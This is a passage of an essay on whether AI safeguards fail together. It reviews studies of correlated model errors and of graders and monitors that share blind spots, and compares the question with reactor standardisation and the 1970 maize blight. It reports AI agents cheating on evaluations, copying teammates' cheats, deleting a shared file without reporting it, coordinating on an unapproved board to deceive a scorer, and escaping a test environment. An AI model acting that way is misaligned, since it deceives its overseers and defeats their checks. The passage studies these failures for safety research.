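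Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show that safeguards fail independently when the required reliability is very high. If two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 uses, an independent pair would fail together once in ten billion, and nobody can run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli also consider the theoretical arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. Safeguards against AI catastrophes present the same difficulty, and testers must also guess what the catastrophe would look like.

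Cost used to limit N-version programming, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes every version, the versions may share even more mistakes than Knight and Leveson's programs did. The map game, where identical AI agents nearly all chose the same opening move, gives some reason to suspect this.

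### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Their data covered several hundred models and came from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
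|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if both chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair of models | 42.3% | 60% |

On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture agreed 7.6 points more often, after allowing for other differences. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

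A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought both for a second opinion would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

These figures don't measure *r*, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. They might both miss four of the same questions, as expected if their errors were independent, or all 20. In either case, they could choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both fail, although joint failures would be five times as common in the second.

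Random guessing is also a low baseline. Question writers often include a tempting wrong answer, and two models could both choose it without having anything special in common. Accurate models miss mainly the harder questions, where one wrong answer may be especially tempting. If the official answer is mistaken, two good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, though some are closer to correct than others.

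Their hiring simulation comes closer to measuring joint failure. Twenty language models scored real CVs against real job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

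In another simulation, firms made the best hires when they all used recent models. These models were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Among the groups that used language models, firms that all relied on a single model made the worst hires.

### One model judging another

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade or monitor other models, because people can't read everything models produce. The second model adds protection only if it catches the first model's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the two models make similar mistakes.

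They began with an existing measure called error consistency. Let *c*ₒ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ the share one would expect if their mistakes were independent. Then

error consistency = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

For example, two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would by chance both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so *c*ₑ is 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their error consistency is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation *r* in the formula for joint failure, so these two are both wrong on 5.5% of questions.

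Goel and colleagues changed the measure so that it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. Their version, CAPA, rises when models fail on the same questions and rises further when they give the same wrong answer. It suits the study of graders, since a grader is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. It is less suited to the study of safeguards, because two safeguards can fail in different ways and still let the harm through.

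Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Each grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Because less accurate models may resemble the graders less, the researchers adjusted for accuracy, and similarity and score still had correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% versus 51%).

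Kim and colleagues found a related bias on HELM. Each grader model marked another model's answer as correct if it matched its own. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

Weak-to-strong training also works less well when the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues tested it on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the stronger model improved more when its weaker supervisor made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The supervisor seems to help partly by supplying knowledge that the stronger model lacks, so a supervisor with the same gaps helps less.

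Goel and colleagues then divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Difficult questions produced only slightly more similarity than easy ones, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow users' requests, often with RLHF. Shared methods at that stage may therefore make models more alike, but this part of the analysis was preliminary, and the models may also have been trained on similar data.

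All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions test knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model refuses a dangerous request or obeys its instructions. The findings are most relevant to automated graders and monitors, where a shared mistake is itself a safety failure. They are much weaker evidence that two developers' safeguards would fail together.

One example in the same article concerns safeguards. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complement to training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Goel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Łucki and others that found the two had similar effects on how a model functions. A developer that used both might think it had two layers of protection when it had little more than one. Goel and colleagues suggest measuring how similar models become after different safety treatments, so that funders can tell which lines of research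 offer something different.

Operators may not notice when a grader shares a model's mistakes, because the two will agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that a system of similar agents can look well checked when every agent has made the same error. It recommends adding other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules, and treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar problem as a possible warning sign.

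### Cheating by different developers' models

Tests of cheating examine actual misbehaviour in models from many developers. An AI agent cheats when it gets a good result by breaking the rules or fooling the scoring system instead of doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its evaluations without prompting any model to cheat. It used a language model to read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. The monitor could miss more if it has the same blind spots as the agents.

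The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how the models behaved on cybersecurity tasks. All of them tried to cheat, so developers evidently have this weakness in common, but the models cheated in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to bypass the test environment's restrictions. A safeguard that watched only internet searches would therefore have worked better on the GPT-5 models than on the Claude models. The institute concluded that the details of training, including safety training, substantially affect cheating, and that capability alone does not explain it.

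The security company Gray Swan found very large differences in how often models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The two sources give the following rates.

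| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest failure rate in the table, 62.8%, is nearly 80 times the lowest, 0.8%, although RLHF is common across the industry. Two Google models differ almost eightfold, so even models from the same developer can fail at very different rates. Small differences may be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

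Models also rank differently on different kinds of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on cheating. If every developer had the same strengths and weaknesses, the rankings would change less from test to test.

However, Gray Swan's percentages are separate rates for each model, so they give little information about whether models cheat on the same occasions. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If each Grok run were paired with a Gemini run on the same task, these rates would be consistent with both models cheating in anywhere from 13.7% to 50.9% of pairs. The minimum is 13.7% because the two rates add up to 113.7%. If the models cheated independently of each other, both would cheat in 32% of pairs.

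A low cheating rate does set a useful limit on how often models can cheat together. GPT-6.2 Astra can't cheat alongside any other model in more than 0.8% of such pairs, whatever methods OpenAI shares with its rivals. That limit holds only for these 25 tasks, and a new situation could still cause several models to fail at once.

Gray Swan publishes its data for each model in each of the 11 test environments. Researchers could use the data to check whether different models cheat most in the same environments, and whether this overlap is greater between developers with similar safety training. The company has also tested 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which would allow a similar comparison. For step 3, researchers would need to know whether the same requests get through on several models.

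### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these tests, each model works alone, but in real use agents increasingly read and build on one another's work, which gives them another way to fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid controlled its contents.

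When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% of agents went on to cheat.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

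The correlation between agents' failures therefore depends on whether they see one another's work, and not only on their training. Agents that rarely cheat alone, and would do so on different occasions, can start cheating together once they see what the others have done. Manski calls this an endogenous effect, and Vaid could isolate it by controlling what the agents saw.

A similar episode took place outside the laboratory in July 2026. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some also escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents all came from one company, so the episode can't show whether a mixture of developers' models would have behaved better. Vaid's results suggest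 that a mixture would offer less protection if the agents could read one another's cheats, and that operators who want independent failures may have to keep some agents apart.

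## Arguments and industrial cases for and against uniformity

Some people who worry about AI think it is lucky that developers build their models in much the same way, and for one kind of disaster the arithmetic supports them. Their view conflicts with step 4 of the argument, which is that a field full of similar safety methods is less safe if those methods tend to fail together.

### Why sameness might be lucky

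The leading developers all train the same basic type of neural network, the transformer, on much the same internet text, so a technique that works on one company's model has a good chance of working on the others. If one company relied on hand-written logic, another bred programs by trial and error, and a third used LSTMs, interpretability researchers would need different tools for each company's systems, and a discovery about one would rarely help with the others.

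Fewer designs also mean fewer chances that one of them is catastrophic. Four developers who share a design take that chance once instead of four times. By this argument, the most worrying developer is the one whose research least resembles everyone else's, even if its models are a little behind. The argument also counts against secrecy, because companies that can't read about one another's methods are more likely to develop different designs.

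Copying can also spread good practices, as it did with RLHF, to companies that would never have paid to develop them. When a developer publishes a fix, rivals whose models have the same design can use it more easily.

### How many failures a disaster needs

Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of building a model with a dangerous flaw. If their designs are identical, there is a 10% chance that all four models have the flaw, and otherwise none does. If their designs are independent, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), but the chance that all four are flawed falls to 0.01% (0.1⁴).

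| Flawed models needed for a disaster | Identical designs | Independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 34% |
| Two | 10% | 5.2% |
| All four | 10% | 0.01% |

The average number of flawed models is 0.4 in both columns, so if harm is proportional to the number of flawed models, identical designs don't change the average harm. They only concentrate the flaws in fewer, worse outcomes.

People who favour uniformity usually have in mind a disaster that a single model can cause, such as an AI system that escapes human control and can't be stopped. Help with biological weapons is similar, because an attacker can try every company's model and needs only one that answers. People who favour diversity tend to imagine failures that other companies can make up for. If one company's models put faults into customers' code, the customers can switch to another company, provided its models don't have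 the same flaw.

When one failure is enough to cause disaster, uniformity is safer even if everyone copies a bad design. Suppose four designs have a 2%, 6%, 12% and 20% chance of a dangerous flaw. If all four are in use and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is 35%. If every developer used the riskiest design, it would be 20%. Fixes also reduce the total risk more when everyone uses the same design. Halving a design's risk from 10% to 5% halves the total risk if everyone uses that design. With four independent designs at 10% each, as in the earlier example, halving the risk of one cuts the total only from 34% to 31%.

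Real designs are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figures probably lie between the two columns. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that models trained on the same data for long enough converge to the same point, whatever their architecture. If so, four architectures trained on the same text would add little variety. But the claim can't be true of everything about a finished model, since Gray Swan found very different cheating rates among models that were probably trained on much the same text.

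The table is also based on the assumption that a design's risk doesn't depend on how many companies use it. A popular design attracts more safety researchers, who may find its flaws sooner, but it also attracts more attackers.

### One base model, several safeguards

Developers could share a base model (the pretrained network before any safety training) and still protect it in different ways. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of some dangerous tendency, and any one safeguard has a 10% chance of missing it. Suppose also that different safeguards fail independently, that the same safeguard gives the same result at every company, and that one failure anywhere is enough for disaster.

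| What the four developers use | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Four different base models, each with its own safeguard | 3.9% |
| One base model, with a different safeguard at each company | 3.4% |
| One base model, with the same safeguard everywhere | 1% |
| One base model, with the same two safeguards everywhere | 0.1% |

In the safest arrangement, every company uses the same two kinds of protection, as in the future where developers A, B and C pool their methods. Combining different protections within each system helps even when one company's failure is enough to endanger everyone.

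Differences between companies are more valuable if a disaster needs all four to fail. If the companies share a base model but each uses a different safeguard, the chance that all four fail is 0.001%, compared with 1% if they all use the same safeguard. In both situations, someone has to have developed more than one good safeguard. The argument for sameness therefore does not refute the case for funding methods that no product uses yet, which Lotfi and colleagues make for unfashionable ideas in general.

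These probabilities are invented, and nobody has real ones for AI. But nuclear power and farming have long records of what happened when many operators used the same design.

### How one type of reactor won

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The magazine cites a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan, who attributed the choice of light water largely to factors other than the technology itself.

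The US Navy chose light water reactors for its submarines because it wanted a compact design. American manufacturers therefore had years of experience with light water when electricity companies began to buy reactors. Each new plant added to that experience and gave the next buyer another reason to choose light water, even if a different type might have turned out better with the same investment. Economists call this lock-in. A design chosen for submarines thus spread to power stations, which had different requirements. A training method that wins on mathematics benchmarks could likewise spread to systems that do something else.

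*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing safer reactors even after severe accidents. If so, the industry lost some variety in its research, much as AI may have done. But variety can also add danger. The industry's worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in a different type of reactor, which the Soviet Union cooled with water but built around graphite. Had every country built only light-water reactors, that accident would not have happened in the form it did. Pressurised-water reactors, the main light-water type, have dominated construction since then.

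### Learning from repetition and from trying alternatives

France and the United States both relied on light-water reactors, but France standardised them far more. From the early 1970s, France built 58 pressurised-water reactors based on proven American designs. Grubler reports in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* that they produced close to 80% of the country's electricity by 2000. American electricity companies bought from several manufacturers and often had plants built to order. David and Rothwell (1996) argue in *Standardization, diversity and learning* that this lack of standardisation made construction costs rise sharply.

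Standardising on one design lets builders learn by repetition, but they have to try several designs to find out which is best. Suppose a country can choose between two reactor designs. The first plant would cost $8 billion with one design and $10 billion with the other, but nobody knows which design is cheaper before building. Each further plant of the same design costs 5% less than the one before. The table gives the expected cost of ten plants.

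| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Alternate between the two designs | $81 billion |
| Pick one at random and build only that | $72 billion |
| Build one of each, then only the cheaper one | $69 billion |

A short period of variety followed by standardisation costs least here. If the country wanted only two plants, picking one design at random would be slightly cheaper than trying both. Permanent variety costs the most because the country gives up much of the learning and keeps paying for the worse design.

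Countries sometimes choose variety for reasons other than learning from it. According to *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, China had Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers at four sites around 2000, partly because financing was constrained.

Safety makes the choice harder. Builders know what a plant cost once they finish it, but a dangerous fault may not show for decades, and by then the country may have built the other nine. In late 2021, the French operator EDF found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant, and later at other plants. It kept about a dozen reactors out of service for checks and repairs. Partly as a result, its nuclear output in France fell by more than a fifth in 2022, to 279 terawatt-hours. There was no accident. France's oldest reactors, which follow the American design more closely, were much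 less prone to the cracking, so differences between generations of plant limited the damage.

### What the nuclear industry did about shared faults

Operators of similar plants can learn from one another's mistakes only if they hear about them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They realised in time what had happened. Eighteen months later, the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The same manufacturer had supplied the reactor, which made the earlier incident relevant, but the operators there had not learned of it, and about half the core melted. American nuclear companies then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to pass on lessons of this kind.

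Regulators also required variety within the plant. In February 1983, two identical circuit breakers that should have shut down the Salem reactor in New Jersey both failed to open, and an operator had to shut it down by hand. The second breaker gave little protection against a fault that affected both. In 1984, American regulators required pressurised-water plants to install backup equipment of a different kind from the normal shutdown system. Plants could still share a reactor design, but their protections had to be more varied, as in the example of one base model with two safeguards.

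Standardisation can apply to a whole plant, to parts of it or to the way people run it. *Nuclear Power Plant Standardization*, a 1981 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared several approaches and noted that they had different implications for safety. The question of how standardised AI should be is too broad for the same reason.

### A labour-saving maize plant

Maize carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top and its female flowers lower down. To produce hybrid seed, growers plant two lines side by side and remove the tassels from one, so that only the other line's pollen can fertilise it. Removing tassels takes a lot of labour. Plants with a cell type called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm make no working pollen, so growers who used them didn't need to remove the tassels. By 1970, more than 85% of American hybrids had this cell type (Bruns, 2017, *Southern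 Corn Leaf Blight*).

Seed companies wanted the cell type because it cut their costs, much as AI companies wanted RLHF because it made their products more useful. But in the seed companies' case, the commercially attractive choice had a hidden weakness. The cell type probably did not spread through imitation alone, since many companies bought their parent lines from the same suppliers.

The seed industry had some warning. Bruns dates the discovery in the Philippines of a dangerous new strain of the leaf blight fungus to 1961. In Wisconsin, the plant pathologist Gayle Worf began investigating another disease, yellow leaf blight, in 1967. According to his account in UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), he and a colleague, Deane Arny, planted inbred lines that were genetically the same except for the cell type. The lines with the Texas type were susceptible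 and the others were resistant, which was good evidence that the cell type caused the susceptibility.

Worf recalled in 2020 that he had told seed producers in autumn 1968 they should return to normal cells for vulnerable sites. The main distributor of parent lines stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf places the great epidemic a year too early, so the details may not be exact. But he and his colleagues published their findings on yellow leaf blight in 1970.

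That summer, the new strain of southern corn leaf blight spread from Florida as far as Minnesota. It destroyed about 15% of the American crop, a loss of $1 billion at the time, or about $8 billion in today's money. Average yields fell from 83.9 to 71.7 bushels an acre, according to *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a chapter reprinted from Doyle's 1985 book attacking the seed industry.

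If plants with the Texas cell type made up 85% of the crop and accounted for all the losses, the blight destroyed a little under a fifth of them, even though they all had the same weakness. Doyle quotes a plant pathologist who credited dry weather in the western Corn Belt with slowing the disease. The fungus needed moisture as well as a susceptible plant, so a wetter summer could have brought much larger losses with the same degree of uniformity.

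### Bad luck or a predictable mistake

In 1972, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that other crops had similar weaknesses. The Sun Magazine's *Tarnished Gold* quotes the committee's observation that all of the country's serious, widespread maize epidemics had come after breeders narrowed the crop's genetic base. This is weak evidence by itself, because much else about farming changed in those years.

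Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, call the epidemic an unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, rather than the catastrophic mistake it is usually described as. They have a point, since the epidemic required a new strain of fungus and suitable weather as well as a uniform crop. But two years earlier, Worf's experiment had already linked the Texas cell type to a different disease. Seed companies could have planted less of the Texas type even without being able to predict the 1970 epidemic.

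Any case against uniformity also has to account for what farmers gained from modern breeding. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* reports that American maize yields had risen by an average of 3% a year for fifty years, while the genetic base of farm crops narrowed. One year's loss of 15% is small by comparison. But those gains can justify only the kinds of uniformity that helped produce them. They were no reason to use the Texas cell type, which was meant to save labour in producing seed and wasn't needed to grow high-yielding hybrids.

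It is also hard to see from the outside which kind of uniformity matters. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, a later review, points out that genetically different plants can still share one trait that exposes them to a disease. American chestnut trees were varied, yet a single fungus nearly wiped them out. Counting the different corn hybrids on sale in 1970 would not have revealed the cell type that most of them shared. Likewise, AI companies could publish very different safety policies while all relying on the same model to grade their tests.

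### How breeders recovered

Maize growers recovered quickly because breeders still had lines with normal cells and seed companies still knew how to remove tassels. By late summer 1970, pathologists had identified the cause and a likely solution (Pataky, 2020, *The Corn Blight of 1970*). The companies went back to removing tassels for the 1971 seed crop. Two years after the epidemic, the average national yield was 10% above the previous record.

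The 1971 harvest was riskier. Companies grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by Doyle's account they had enough new resistant seed that spring for only about 23% of the crop. They sent much of it to the South to slow the disease's return, and sold mixtures of resistant and susceptible seed in the Midwest. Even so, losses that year were small. If Doyle's figure is right, better weather and changes such as earlier planting must have prevented much of the damage before the new seed was widely available.

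*Development of a novel recessive genetic male sterility system* reports that many years later, removing tassels was still the main method of producing hybrid seed, although doing it by machine can cut the parent plants' seed yield by as much as 40%. This loss resembles a safety tax that competitors all kept accepting after they had seen what happened without it.

Not every country acted on the American experience. South African breeders withdrew the Texas type only after their own outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*. Restoring variety in general was much harder than removing the one trait that had failed. The 1972 report had recommended broadening the genetic base of major crops, but nearly two decades later some breeders and scientists still feared that uniformity was increasing worldwide.

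### How far AI resembles reactors and maize

AI developers can replace a faulty design much faster than reactor builders or maize breeders could. A reactor runs for decades, and maize breeders had to wait a season for new seed to grow, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. Developers also release new models every few months, so a mistake need not last as long as the lead of light-water reactors. This weakens the comparison with reactors more than the one with maize.

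Replacing a flawed model quickly helps only if the replacement doesn't share the flaw. A company could go back to its previous model in an afternoon, but that model probably came from much the same training and may have the same problem. Maize breeders could return to a method that had worked for decades, but nobody has an equally mature alternative to RLHF, so AI developers could switch a model off quickly and still have nothing safer to run in its place. They also can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded, and those could stay in use long after the developer found a fault, as the Texas cell type did in South Africa.

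Maize is the closer comparison for deliberate attacks on AI systems. The National Academies explain that a pest in a uniform crop only has to overcome one genetic type, and that large plantings give it more opportunities to evolve. People who try to get past an AI system's safeguards also keep trying new methods, and a trick that works on every company's models is more useful to them than one that works on only one model. The cracks in French reactor pipes did not adapt to repairs, so reactors are a closer comparison for accidental faults in a shared design, particularly faults that stay hidden during testing.

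Neither history includes the disaster that people who favour uniformity fear most, one that permanently harms everyone. Farmers planted again after the blight, and other countries could still run their reactors after Chernobyl. If a single AI system could cause permanent harm to everyone, there would be no chance to correct the design afterwards. That makes it more valuable to have fewer designs to check beforehand, and also to put more than one kind of safeguard around each.

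Maintaining alternatives may cost less in AI than it did in the nuclear industry, where testing a new type of reactor meant building one. Cowan and Foray argued that simulation and electronic networks make it affordable to maintain alternative technologies for much longer. AI researchers can try a safety method on small models for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading one. But the results may not hold for much larger models, so a developer would eventually have to pay for a full-scale test.

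Someone would also have to know where the shared weaknesses are. The National Academies list three things to track in farming: how much land each variety covers, how pests are changing, and which genes the main varieties share. Seed companies kept their sales figures private, and data on shared genes were scarce. For AI, outsiders can estimate how widely people use each model and follow new methods of attack. They know much less about which developers use the same training data, grading models or monitoring software, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep that information private.
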